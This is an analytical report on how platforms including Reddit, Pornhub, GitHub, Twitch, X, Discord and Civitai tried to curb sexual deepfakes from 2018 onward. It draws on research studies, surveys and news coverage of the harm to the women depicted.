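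An independent website is also hard to close permanently. In 2022 Cloudflare and a series of other internet companies stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) found in *No Easy Way Out* that about 87% of the forum's casual users left but half of its core members stayed, and overall activity fell by about half. The operators controlled their own data, so they could restore the site whenever they found a new provider.

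These findings about size and membership fit MrDeepFakes fairly well. A ban drives away casual members, and a dedicated site gives the committed ones somewhere to settle. The findings about hostility do not apply. A hate forum does harm partly through what people say there, so a calmer tone is an improvement, but MrDeepFakes was more dangerous because it was friendly. Four out of five technical questions got an answer, half of those within about three and a half hours, and a beginner who gets patient help is more likely to finish a video.

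Post counts can also mislead. People usually stop seeing a hateful comment within days, while a video can collect views for years after its maker has lost interest. A few hundred people supplied nearly everything on MrDeepFakes, so the site could have kept growing even if most of its members had left. The numbers of active makers, new files and views are better measures of such a community.

Criminal markets are a better comparison for the later years. Vu and colleagues recall that after the FBI closed Silk Road, a large online drug market, the trade split among several smaller ones. When police acted against services that knock websites offline for a fee, attacks fell, but the business recovered quickly. Buyers and sellers with money at stake have good reason to find one another again. The deepfake community had hardly any paid trade when Reddit banned it in February 2018, so the ban had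 a better chance of scattering its members than it would have had five years later.

### What the 2018 ban probably achieved

Nobody measured the effect of Reddit's ban directly, and it would be hard to measure now. The forum lasted only about two months, according to Timmerman and colleagues, and was growing for most of that time, so it never had a normal level of activity to compare with.

Timmerman and colleagues' comparison of post counts comes closest to measuring the ban's effect. The MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, about 9.5% of what r/deepfakes had in January 2018. This comparison overstates the ban's effect, perhaps by a lot, because FakeApp was released in January 2018 and some of the excitement would have faded anyway. The count also leaves out Voat, Discord and the comments under MrDeepFakes' own videos. Even so, a tenfold difference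 is large, and one member wrote in August 2018 that the community had lost many members because of the bans by Reddit, Gfycat, Twitter, Discord and Pornhub.

The most likely benefit is that fewer people came across the material by chance. Subscribers to r/deepfakes saw its posts in their Reddit feeds, whereas people had to go looking for MrDeepFakes. The comparison with other banned forums supports this, since the members who tend to leave after a ban are newcomers and casual users.

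Learning to make deepfakes probably became harder too, at least for a while. Beginners lost the busiest place to ask questions, and general programming sites offered little help. On Stack Overflow, the largest of these sites, Timmerman and colleagues found only fifteen questions about the leading face-swapping program, nine of them unanswered. Later events suggest that such obstacles matter. In May 2022 Google banned the training of deepfakes on its cloud computing service, which many members used because it was free. Some found ways round the ban, while others faced interruptions or had to consider paying for hardware. Han and colleagues judge, on evidence they admit is anecdotal, that changes like this make deepfakes difficult or expensive enough to turn away people with less skill or money.

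MrDeepFakes gradually replaced what beginners had lost in the ban. Its main guide to the software had two million views by the time of Han and colleagues' study. By November 2023, the forum had more than six times as many registered profiles as r/deepfakes had subscribers when it closed. The ban may partly explain why the site was quiet in its first years, but public interest in deepfakes was also lower then, and nobody has separated the two effects.

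## 2018 to 2024: Pornhub and GitHub move from loose rules to removals

MrDeepFakes ran its own website, but people who made deepfakes also relied on larger companies. Pornhub, one of the busiest sites on the internet, could give their videos an audience. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, hosted the main face-swapping programs. Pornhub banned deepfakes in February 2018 but barely enforced the ban for almost three years. GitHub had no rule about deepfake tools until 2024, though it removed copies of a notorious nudify tool in 2019.

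### Pornhub's ban in practice

Two months after Pornhub's announcement, BuzzFeed's Charlie Warzel searched the site for "deepfake" and found more than 70 such videos. The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018) reported his findings and added that Pornhub had cleared the results for "deepfakes" but not for "deepfake" or "deep fakes". Blocking a search term doesn't remove any videos, and these were still easy to find under the other spellings. Warzel's count was a minimum, since his search could find only videos that uploaders had labelled.

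The Daily Dot was more generous, writing that the announcement and users' reports had "apparently been enough to discourage uploaders". That may have been true of new videos, but later in 2018 Vice's *Gfycat’s AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn’t Working* reported that plenty of deepfakes were still easy to find on Pornhub.

The Vice article was mainly about Gfycat, which had promised to catch deepfakes with software that recognised celebrities' faces. Gfycat ran the software only on new uploads. It said checking more than 40 million older files would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it relied on users to report those. When Vice sent links to some well-known deepfakes, Gfycat deleted them. The reporter then uploaded one of the deleted videos, and it was still up several hours later.

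Pornhub also depended on reports, and offered a removal form to anyone who appeared in a video without consent or suspected that someone else had. As with Reddit's first-party reports, the form helped the woman in a deepfake only once she knew the video existed. Other viewers had usually gone looking for it, so they were less likely to report it.

### The purge of December 2020

On December 4, 2020, the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, and Visa and Mastercard began investigating. On December 8, Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users, banned downloads and promised more moderation (SiliconANGLE, *Pornhub has just removed the majority of its videos*, 2020). Two days later, both card companies blocked payments to the site (Fortune, *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020). Kristof wrote that Mastercard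 had told him it had confirmed illegal material on the site (Evening Express, 2020).

On December 14, Pornhub applied the new standard to its existing videos. It suspended everything that did not come from its commercial "content partners" or from members of its Model Program, who had to verify their age. BuzzFeed News reported that searchable videos fell from 13.5 million to 2.9 million, a drop of nearly four-fifths. Other counts from that day differ because reporters took them while the number was still changing. Pornhub said it might restore some videos once it had a new process for verifying users.

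Input, a technology news site, inferred from the timing that financial pressure was the deciding factor. That is convincing for the old videos, which Pornhub left up until the card companies withdrew. But Pornhub had restricted new uploads before the withdrawal, though the card companies' investigation may have influenced that decision too.

Deepfakes played little part in the purge. Journalists had been writing about deepfakes on Pornhub since 2018 without prompting a similar response, and the accusations that led Visa and Mastercard to act concerned filmed abuse of real people. The purge must have removed many deepfakes, but the published totals do not list them separately.

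Pornhub complained that anti-pornography groups had singled it out for a problem that Facebook and other mainstream sites shared. This was true of some of its critics, but their motives didn't change whether the videos were on the site, and Pornhub itself acknowledged 118 incidents of child sexual abuse material. The loss of card payments also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, including some performers who told BuzzFeed News that it had halved their income.

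### What verifying uploaders can and cannot establish

Under Pornhub's 2018 ban, someone had to recognise each video as a deepfake and report it, and the uploader could then post it again from a new account. After December 2020, Pornhub only had to check who had uploaded a video, so it could take down ten million old videos in a day without anyone watching them. Verified uploaders also have more to lose, because victims or the police can trace them and they cannot easily return under another name. Most people who post deepfakes would presumably rather not give a company their legal name.

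Pornhub removed a great deal of harmless material along with the abuse. Before the change, anyone could upload anything, and users had posted gaming videos and a bootleg recording of the musical *Hamilton*.

Verifying an uploader's identity, and perhaps age, does not establish that the people in the video consented. A face-swap shows a performer's body with another woman's face, and the uploader may be neither of them. The same gap exists with real footage. Pornhub kept the production company Girls Do Porn as a content partner even while twenty-two women were suing the company for fraud. Prosecutors later charged the company with sex trafficking. To establish consent, a site would need evidence from every person shown, including the woman whose face was added.

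Some uploaders may have moved to other sites. MrDeepFakes began growing rapidly just after the purge, but public interest in deepfakes was also rising then, so the timing alone is not enough to show that the purge contributed.

### Face-swap code and DeepNude

Deciding what to remove is harder for a site that hosts code than for one that hosts videos. The same face-swapping program can make a parody, a film effect or pornography, and researchers who build deepfake detectors need to study such programs. The maker of a popular series of fake Tom Cruise videos used DeepFaceLab, which was also the favourite program on MrDeepFakes, the main site for sexual deepfakes. Vice pointed out that his harmless videos were only two clicks from MrDeepFakes, because he linked to DeepFaceLab's GitHub page, which linked to that site.

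Most of the world's amateur deepfakes ran on code from eight GitHub repositories, or project folders, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, surveyed the tools on the open web. *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes* (Volkert and Ajder, 2020) called free software of this kind the main force behind the growing trade in deepfakes, since people who sold them relied on it too.

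The nudify app DeepNude had no comparable range of uses. The free version put a watermark over each fake nude, and the $50 version stamped "FAKE" in a corner, but users could remove either mark. Its creator withdrew the app in late June 2019, after four days on the market, following a backlash that included prominent figures in AI, according to a Cisco blog post.

The code soon reappeared on GitHub as an open-source project, and by July 9 GitHub had disabled several copies. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the project broke GitHub's acceptable use policy, and that GitHub investigated reports of abuse but did not monitor uploads proactively. GitHub therefore didn't need a new rule to remove a tool that only made fake nudes. But like Pornhub, it relied on complaints, so anyone could have saved the code before GitHub removed it. By February 2020, Volkert and Ajder had found paid websites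 that cloned "a popular app" for removing women's clothes, almost certainly DeepNude.

### How one project's contributors saw their responsibility

After Reddit closed r/deepfakes, the original face-swapping code remained in GitHub projects that were open to any contributor. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven people from one such project, which they do not name. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Some wrote or tested the code, others moderated discussions or helped users, and some used the program as a hobby or for work.

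The researchers chose this project because it had publicly opposed non-consensual pornography, and they recruited volunteers through a message a project leader posted in its chat server. The interviews therefore show how relatively conscientious contributors reasoned and are a poor guide to what deepfake programmers in general believed.

Most of the interviewees placed responsibility on the user. One said that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting, and others compared the program to Photoshop. They also appealed to "Freedom 0", the principle that anyone may use free software for any purpose. The project's licence guarantees that freedom, and one leader lamented that he therefore could not control what people did with the program. Widder and colleagues note that he did not mention his own part in choosing the licence.

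The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography and a watermark to identify the results as fake. They rejected both because anyone can edit open-source code and remove such features. One leader feared that users would then move to a copy run by people with no ethical rules.

The program's leaders relied on controlling their community instead. They stated publicly that the program was for ethical uses only, banned people from the chat server for even discussing sexual content, and refused technical help to anyone making pornography. They applied these rules to consensual pornography too, because they had no practical way to check consent. One leader said that refusing support was the best they could do. This was a real sanction because the software was hard to use, but it worked only on people who admitted what they were making. Another leader sometimes saw evidence of pornographic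 use in the program's crash reports and ignored it, because the reports helped him fix bugs.

Pressure from larger companies also encouraged these rules. Google had dropped the project from its search results, Discord had banned some of its members, and GitHub had hidden its page from anyone not logged in. To get the GitHub restriction lifted, the leader adopted a code of conduct and worked with GitHub to delete old pornographic images from the project's discussion threads. He and his colleagues thought it unfair that a rival project, whose description fits DeepFaceLab, linked directly to a pornographic site and apparently faced no such restrictions.

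Widder and colleagues also cite an earlier study of posts on Reddit and GitHub that found a tension between moderation and the open-source ethos. The project's history supports that finding, but it also shows that programmers committed to open code will moderate a community when a company they depend on insists.

### GitHub's 2024 rule

GitHub proposed a rule about deepfake tools on April 18, 2024, and put it into effect in May after a 30-day comment period. The rule bans projects built to make non-consensual intimate imagery with synthetic media, as well as those that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" this use. It originally covered disinformation as well. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) compares this approach to GitHub's malware policy, which allows code that security researchers can learn from but bans projects that do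 active harm.

In GitHub's public discussion *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one programmer asked whether the rule would ban Stable Diffusion. He or she objected that exempting general-purpose tools would make the rule largely ineffective, since people commonly used Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee replied that the rule would not ban it, because it was a general-purpose tool. Another commenter wondered what would stop a project from advertising itself as something else.

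GitHub responded by looking at more than the code. A later version of the rule on its policy pages lists what staff may consider, including how a project is configured and marketed, which sites it links to and what kind of support its maintainers give. The project in Widder and colleagues' study had tried to control much the same things.

While the discussion was still open, DeepFaceLab's developer wrote that GitHub would remove his project in three days. A GitHub employee replied that the company wanted to keep the project public "with a few modifications", and the support team told him to delete his links to MrDeepFakes. He objected that the links led only to the forum, not the videos, and called the policy a witch hunt. He also threatened to give his next program only to "VIP customers".

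Han and colleagues record that GitHub disabled DeepFaceLab in August 2024 for breaking its terms of service. *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, from the campaign group the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), says that GitHub also removed several other repositories but does not name them. NCOSE had put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List" two years running, and it credits its own campaign for the rule change. GitHub began considering the change a week after the 2024 list appeared, but the timing is weak evidence of NCOSE's influence because GitHub was also facing a wave of proposed deepfake laws, which it gave as one reason for the change.

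The removal of DeepFaceLab apparently did not last. In May 2025, Ars Technica (2025) reported that the project was on GitHub and had been read-only since November 2024. GitHub may have restored it after the developer deleted the links, though that is a guess.

If so, DeepFaceLab came back with the same code and capabilities, much as the rule's critics had predicted. But deleting the links still had some value. In the parts of the MrDeepFakes forum devoted to sexual videos, half of the threads that Han and colleagues counted were about solving technical problems. A program that no longer links beginners to such a forum is less useful for making pornography, even if its code is unchanged.

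### Was the technology inevitable?

Many of the contributors Widder and colleagues interviewed said deepfakes would have spread whatever they did. People had already copied the original code widely, and rival programs were easy to find. One contributor recalled that when GitHub removed a program popular with music pirates, copies multiplied. The academic paper on DeepFaceLab, which Han and colleagues discuss, similarly argues that suppressing the work would not have stopped its development, though it does not directly address sexual imagery.

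The DeepNude case supports the contributors' view, since its creator had a change of heart too late to stop the code from spreading. The history of filters also supports it. Han and colleagues found nine adapted copies of a face-swap program that had a nudity filter, and seven of them bypassed the filter. Once an expert had shared an unlocked version, people who couldn't edit code could use it too. This weakens the argument of one of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, who thought restrictions would still stop most people because they just wanted a result and lacked the skill to change the program.

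The weaker part of the argument is the claim that every program and every contributor is replaceable. Two programs produced most of the deepfakes on MrDeepFakes. Members preferred DeepFaceLab partly because its developer had "no issues" with sexual uses, while the team behind the other program refused to acknowledge those uses. That refusal did not stop anyone, because users could turn to DeepFaceLab. If DeepFaceLab's developer had also refused, members would have needed another skilled volunteer to maintain a complicated program and help beginners use it. They might have found one, but probably not immediately.

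Computing power is also much harder to replace than code. According to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*, a convincing deepfake can need more memory than an ordinary computer's graphics card has, which made Google's cloud computing service, Colab, appealing. One member of MrDeepFakes reported that Colab did in an hour what had taken his own computer a day, and Han and colleagues counted 92 links to it on the forum, against 26 to the next most popular service. When Google banned deepfake training there in 2022, a DeepFaceLab developer learned of the ban from a warning that his code might not be allowed. TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* noted that Google gave no reason and may have been thinking of costs rather than ethics. Google could withdraw its computers from everyone at once, but GitHub could not take back code that people had already downloaded.

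Somebody would very likely have built face-swapping software anyway, because programmers could work from published research. Members of MrDeepFakes linked to code from 43 academic papers. But particular people chose to offer a free, well-maintained program and to send beginners from its page to a pornographic forum. Some contributors conceded that stopping their work might "delay" the technology but dismissed the delay as pointless, although it would have mattered to the women whose faces people used in the meantime.

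## 2023 to 2024: Scandals on Twitch and X and the rules that followed

Reddit, Pornhub and GitHub aimed their rules at people who posted deepfakes or built the software that made them. The many more people who only watched got little attention until January 2023, when users of the livestreaming site Twitch learned that a popular streamer had paid to see sexual deepfakes of women who worked on the site. A year later, fake images of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X (formerly Twitter), which had banned such images in 2018.

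### A colleague's browser tab

Brandon Ewing, who streams as Atrioc, had more than 300,000 followers on Twitch. When he switched windows during a broadcast, viewers noticed a browser tab open to a site that sold deepfakes of female streamers. According to Tubefilter's *Atrioc goes offline after getting caught with deepfakes of female content creators* (2023), he admitted paying for access to one maker's collection and blamed adverts he had seen on an ordinary website. In a tearful apology, described by New Lines Magazine, he called making and watching deepfake pornography detestable and said his lapse was a one-off that grew out of an interest in AI. He stopped streaming for a while and stepped back from an events company he had founded with other streamers.

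Vice's *‘You Feel So Violated’* reports that after his mistake, screenshots spread the site's name, the images and the names of more than a dozen women. Sweet Anita, one of those women, wrote that she learned of the fakes of her from the news story. QTCinderella, another, criticised journalists whose coverage sent more people to the site. SVG's *Twitch Finally Broke Its Silence On Deepfake Scandal* cites the reporter Kat Tenbarge, who posted that February 2023 had more deepfake uploads than any other month. The publicity may have contributed, but uploads had been growing quickly since 2021, so a record would not have been surprising without it.

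QTCinderella wrote that seeing the pictures had left her with severe body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with how her body looked. The Carillon's *AI and problematic deepfake websites* reported a statement by Maya Higa, who had never made sexual content. She compared having thousands of strangers comment on her sexualised body to being assaulted at a party in 2018. The pictures harmed both women even though everyone discussing them knew they were fake.

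Viewers disagreed about how much Ewing had done wrong. Know Your Meme's *Atrioc Deepfake Pornography Controversy* records that many commenters thought the story was merely about a man watching porn. QTCinderella was angry at people like Ewing. We Got This Covered's *Twitch Star QTCinderella To Sue Deepfake Website After Atrioc Incident* quotes her as saying that anyone able to look at women who had never agreed to this is "the problem".

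Earlier arguments about celebrity fakes had mostly concerned people who made or posted them and would never meet the woman. Ewing had not made any, but he knew several of the women personally, according to Vanderbilt University's *Twitch.tv's Deepfake Pornography Controversy*, and QTCinderella had been a close friend. The forum MrDeepFakes would have counted a streamer with more than 100,000 Twitch followers as a celebrity and so a permitted target, but Ewing might have to work with her. The case raised the question of whether a person wrongs a colleague by privately watching a fake that somebody else made, which the platforms' rules had hardly addressed.

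The best argument that making a deepfake purely for oneself is not wrong is that it resembles having a private sexual fantasy, which people do not generally condemn. Yet most people feel that the deepfake is wrong. The philosopher Carl Öhman, as summarised by Umbach and colleagues, calls this the "pervert's dilemma". He answers that the wrong becomes clear only when one considers the whole practice against a background of gender inequality and violence against women, rather than a single act in isolation.

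The analogy to fantasy fits a paying viewer less well than someone who makes fakes alone for himself. Ewing paid someone for making the fakes, and they were on a website where other people could find them, as thousands then did. Unlike a fantasy, they could also be shown on a livestream by accident. These differences don't make watching as bad as making or selling, but they do give an answer to the commenters who saw only a man watching porn.

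Some people who took the harm seriously still doubted that bans were the right response. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) argued that censorship and the language of gender-based violence were neither the only nor the best way to deal with the case. The argument has some force, because part of the women's complaint was about how a colleague had treated them, which a content rule can do little about.

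### What Twitch prohibited

Twitch responded on March 7, 2023, more than a month after the broadcast. Its rules already banned sexual deepfakes, but it said it was making the ban more explicit "for the sake of clarity" (Tubefilter, 2023). PC Gamer's *Twitch starts to address 'deepfake porn'* quotes the two changes. Under the policy on sexual violence and exploitation, Twitch could indefinitely suspend users on the first offence for intentionally promoting, creating or sharing the images. Under the nudity policy, it would remove the images and penalise the streamer even if they appeared only briefly or the streamer showed them to express outrage.

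GameSpot's *Twitch Is Taking Action On Deepfake Porn* described this as harsher penalties. Twitch said it wanted to "make it more clear" what could happen, so the company may well have been able to impose the same suspension before.

On advice from Danielle Citron and the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, Twitch also replaced the term "deepfake porn" with "synthetic non-consensual exploitative images". It objected to "porn" because the word implies consent, and it avoided "deepfake" because there are other ways to make such images. The new term made it clear that fakes made by hand in a photo editor counted too.

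The rule against showing fake nudes, even to express outrage, was strict but easy to defend. A streamer who shows one to denounce it still exposes the whole audience to it, and the woman depicted has no more say than if he had shown it for fun. He can describe the image instead and lose little. The rule is harder on a woman who wants to show a fake of herself to explain what somebody did to her, since its wording makes no exception for the person depicted.

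A later version of Twitch's *Community Guidelines* lists deepfake intimate images of an identifiable person under sexual harassment, and the nudity section no longer mentions outrage. The result is probably the same, because Twitch bans nearly all nudity, real or fictional, and suspends accounts even for showing prohibited sexual content by accident.

These rules cover what Ewing showed on his stream but not what he had done before it. Twitch's announcement said that "creation, promotion, or viewing" of the images was not welcome on Twitch, but neither rule mentions viewing. Ewing would not clearly have broken either rule if he had closed the tab before streaming.

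### What Twitch could not reach, and what it left out

Twitch could not delete the images because they were on another company's website. It offered streamers advice, including a training session on March 14 with the Revenge Porn Helpline. It also referred them to StopNCII, a service that turns an intimate image into a digital fingerprint that participating companies can use to recognise copies.

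Twitch does not use those fingerprints. Twitch (2024) explained in a letter to US senators that rebroadcasting a video on a livestream changes its pixels, so existing matching technology fails to recognise it. That is a fair explanation for live video, but it is less convincing for the pictures that streamers upload and Twitch stores, such as custom emotes, because these are much closer to what the technology was built for.

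The letter also said that in the second half of 2023, staff reviewed 95% of reports within an hour and 99.95% within a day. Those figures don't show how many reports concerned deepfakes or how often reviewers removed anything. The letter also noted that Twitch does not let users send images in chat, which may matter more than review speed because it removes one of the easiest ways to share a fake there.

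Twitch had more power over its users than over deepfake files. It already bans users for some things they do elsewhere, including publishing someone's home address with malicious intent, even if neither person was using Twitch at the time. Its list of off-site offences does not include deepfakes, and it investigates unlisted conduct on other sites only if it relates to an incident on Twitch. So a streamer who sold deepfakes of colleagues on another website might keep his channel. Twitch could have added making and selling deepfakes to the list. It is difficult to prove who runs an anonymous site, but several offences already on the list are just as hard to prove.

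QTCinderella announced that she would sue the site's creator, but Sports Illustrated's *Twitch to ban streamers who show explicit deepfake videos* reports that she found US law inadequate. When Umbach and colleagues reviewed state laws, only four states had laws specifically about deepfake pornography.

In December 2023 Twitch relaxed its rules to allow some nudity in drawings and other digital art, then reversed the decision almost at once. PetaPixel's *Twitch Allowed Nudity Then Immediately Changed Its Mind, Citing AI* (2023) quotes the company as saying that it "went too far", because AI can make images that are hard to tell from photographs. Reddit, by contrast, had exempted fictional people from its rules that July. Twitch's blanket ban is much easier to enforce, especially on live video, but it also restricts artists.

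### Discord's private servers

Discord had less opportunity than Twitch to see what its users were doing because many of its groups, called servers, admit people only by invitation. The company had treated sexual deepfakes as revenge porn since 2018, and in March 2023 Neowin listed it with Reddit and Twitter among the platforms that had banned deepfake pornography. In July 2023, Discord added an explicit ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, according to NBC News.

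Enforcing such rules on a private server depends heavily on reports, but only members can see what is posted there, and those who joined for the fakes have no reason to report them. The woman in a fake is also less likely to come across it, or to hear about it from a friend or a stranger, than she would be on a public forum. Umbach and colleagues name Discord as a place where victims may never find out about images of themselves.

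Software can help only up to a point. A file hash identifies a picture that somebody has already reported, so it misses newly made ones. A nudity detector can find a naked body, but Discord allows consensual adult content in some places, and the picture doesn't show whether the woman agreed.

The only other people who can report a private server are members who change their minds and outsiders who get in. In 2018, Discord acted after a journalist contacted it. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that little synthetic intimate imagery is shared on private servers. When Discord learns of a server, it can close the whole thing, which is more effective than deleting single pictures, but the members can regroup, as they did in 2018.

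### Taylor Swift on X

In late January 2024, sexual fakes of Taylor Swift spread publicly on X. The Verge reported that one post received more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in the roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account that had posted it. The view count measures how many times X displayed the post, so fewer people than that saw it, but it also excludes copies posted by other accounts.

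On January 27 X blocked searches for Swift's name. An executive called the block a temporary precaution, and X lifted it two days later. The block also hid ordinary news about her and, like Pornhub's blocked search terms in 2018, did not delete any content. It probably kept some curious people away while staff looked for copies. This approach can work only for someone famous enough that strangers search for her name, and only for a short time, because a platform cannot hide such a person indefinitely.

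X had a rule but failed to enforce it, in a case where enforcement should have been unusually easy. The victim was one of the most famous people in the world, her fans were reporting the posts in large numbers, and journalists were watching. The 2024 audit of reports to X suggests that a woman with none of these advantages could expect to wait longer for X to act.

The website 404 Media traced the Swift images to a Telegram group whose members had been using a Microsoft image generator. Microsoft ran the generator as a closed service and soon strengthened its safeguards.

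### What the public condemned

The Twitch and X cases produced new rules and a great deal of publicity, but it is less clear whether they changed what people consider acceptable. In the largest survey on the subject, Umbach and colleagues questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling company YouGov in May and June 2023, a few months after the Twitch case. Only 28.1% of respondents said they knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so whatever effect the scandal had among streamers, it had not made most people familiar with the subject.

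All respondents received an explanation of the term and then rated whether each act should be a crime, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). The table shows how far apart the average ratings were when the person depicted was not a celebrity.

| Act that respondents judged more harshly | Act that they judged less harshly | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a sexual deepfake | Viewing one | 0.68 |
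| Secretly or otherwise non-consensually filming someone | Making a sexual deepfake | 0.56 |
| Paying someone to make a deepfake | Making it oneself | 0.33 |
| Sharing a real intimate image | Sharing a deepfake | 0.27 |

Respondents in every country judged viewing least harshly. Men were more lenient than women about all the acts and were 3.5 times as likely to say they had watched celebrity deepfake pornography. Across the sample, 6.2% said they had watched it, and 2.9% said they had watched fakes of ordinary people.

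The public judged fakes of celebrities and fakes of ordinary people almost the same, though Umbach and colleagues had expected more leniency about celebrities. The gap was 0.03 both for viewing a fake and for paying someone to make one. This is strong evidence that MrDeepFakes' rule about celebrities did not reflect any wider belief.

The question about crime is an imperfect measure of norms. A person can think it contemptible to watch a fake of a colleague and still not want the police involved, so the low score for viewing may partly reflect caution about criminal law. South Korea is an exception in punishing the viewing of non-consensual intimate imagery, with up to three years in prison, yet respondents there reported one of the highest rates of victimisation, at 3.1%. Umbach and colleagues reasonably conclude that laws alone are not enough, though the high rate may also be one reason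 South Korea passed a strict law.

Respondents could also add comments, and 1,296 left relevant ones. About 43% of those comments condemned deepfake pornography, and only about 4% blamed victims. These percentages are less reliable than the rest of the survey because the two researchers who sorted the comments agreed only slightly more often than chance. Their agreement scores were between 0.135 and 0.225, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

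For *Violation of my body* (2024), a smaller American study of acceptability rather than crime, Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them without their consent. In the median scenario, 89.5% found making the deepfake unacceptable and about 94% found sharing it unacceptable, but only 52.8% found seeking it out unacceptable. Some of the scenarios were not sexual, so the 52.8% figure does not measure opposition to seeking out sexual deepfakes specifically. Respondents objected more strongly when the deepfake showed a sexual act.

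The two studies asked different questions of different samples and found the same gap. The American result is especially striking because respondents were more tolerant of viewers even when they imagined themselves as the person in the deepfake. They may have thought that a viewer adds nothing to a harm someone else has already done. Ewing's defenders thought roughly the same, and Twitch's rules, which punish promoting, creating and sharing, make a similar distinction.

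Neither study can show that attitudes changed, because each questioned people only once. The public probably already condemned making and sharing sexual deepfakes before the scandals on Twitch and X. Umbach and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which respondents considered making and posting deepfake pornography very harmful and deserving of punishment, even if it was labelled as fake. The people most involved seem to have had different norms from the start. Umbach and colleagues also cite research which found that Reddit users who discussed deepfakes were generally in favour of the technology, whatever its consequences.

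A later survey suggests that disapproval is still not universal. In the survey of 1,700 people, which British police commissioned and The Guardian reported on in November 2025, 13% saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and another 12% were neutral. Its questions differed from those of the 2023 survey, so the results do not show whether attitudes changed.

Broad survey questions may also hide differences in sympathy between victims. Eaton et al. (2025), who study reactions to sexualised deepfake abuse, draw on earlier research linking victims' gender and race to how much people blame them and how much harm people think they have suffered. The streamers and Swift had large audiences ready to defend them. Answers to questions only about "ordinary people" cannot show whether the public would be as sympathetic to a woman it was less inclined to believe.

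## 2022 to early 2025: Civitai allows models of real people

Microsoft could strengthen the safeguards on its image generator after the fake Swift pictures spread because the model ran on computers that Microsoft controlled. Nobody had that kind of control over Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI released the model's weights in 2022 and anyone with a suitable computer could run it without a filter. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, call it the first open-source foundation model for turning text into pictures. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, describe its release as pivotal because it made good pictures possible on fairly modest hardware.

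Moderators used to judging pictures and videos now had to deal with uploaded models as well. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that a model is harder to moderate than a post because it is both content and a tool. It can contain traces of its training material, and it can also generate new material. Moderators have to run a model to see what it produces, whereas they can judge a picture by looking at it.

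Hugging Face had faced this problem in the summer of 2022, when a researcher uploaded a text model that he had trained on 4chan posts. The company had no policy for this. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the model up with more warnings and without the online demonstration, but staff eventually blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Users of Civitai, which opened a few months later, made the same argument about models of real people.

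### How a LoRA adapter works

Most likeness models are LoRA adapters, and a little arithmetic explains why they spread so easily. An image model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of learned numbers. Each matrix, W, converts the numbers entering one part of the model into the numbers leaving it. Ordinary further training can change every number in W. In LoRA, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, W stays frozen and training changes only some small matrices that sit alongside it. The adapted model then uses this in place of W:

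W + BA

Suppose W measures 1,024 by 1,024 and so holds 1,048,576 numbers. With a rank of 8, B measures 1,024 by 8 and A measures 8 by 1,024. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the model can add it to W. But B and A hold only 8,192 numbers each, or 16,384 in total, about 1.6% as many as W.

BA can change the output in only eight independent directions, which would severely limit a model learning to draw from nothing. But the base model can already draw skin, hair and lighting, so the adapter only has to shift the output towards one face.

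Training an adapter takes less computation because the computer adjusts far fewer numbers, although it still has to run the whole base model. Hawkins and colleagues report that creators needed only a small set of photographs and a consumer-grade computer, which puts private people at risk as well as film stars. Adapter files are also small, and so easy to store and copy, because they contain only the B and A matrices and the user already has W. Of the 231,252 models that Wagner and Cetinic collected from Civitai, 221,304 were some type of adapter.

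People can also add adapters together. If one adapter reproduces a woman's face and another reproduces a sexual pose, the model can draw her in that pose. Neither adapter has to be trained on a sexual picture of her. *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* reported in August 2023 that Civitai hosted both kinds of model. 404 Media's reporters had seen the resulting images on Civitai, on its Discord server and elsewhere.

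### A rule about pictures

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai as a "passion project" for Stable Diffusion users (Goldman, *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*). People could already share models on Hugging Face, but Civitai showed sample pictures beside each model and let users rate and comment on it. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had 10 million visitors a month by November 2023. It reportedly had fewer than ten employees, according to Gorwa and Veale.

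At first Civitai had almost no moderation. Staff told users that they had copied the terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". Some Stable Diffusion users were unhappy with the result, and one complained that the site had been "overrun by horny teenage boys".

Civitai published a fuller policy in mid-2023. It banned images of real people in a "mature or suggestive context" and told users to follow a "conservative high school dress code" when depicting them. That November, Civitai extended its rules to images that users generated with its online tool, apparently even if they never posted them.

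None of these rules banned models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues quote Civitai as saying that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and that it did not condone depicting people in ways they had not agreed to. Yet a man could train and upload a model of a woman from her photographs without asking her, as long as she was clothed in the sample pictures. Moderators checked new pictures made with a model of a real person before they appeared on the site, but only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person.

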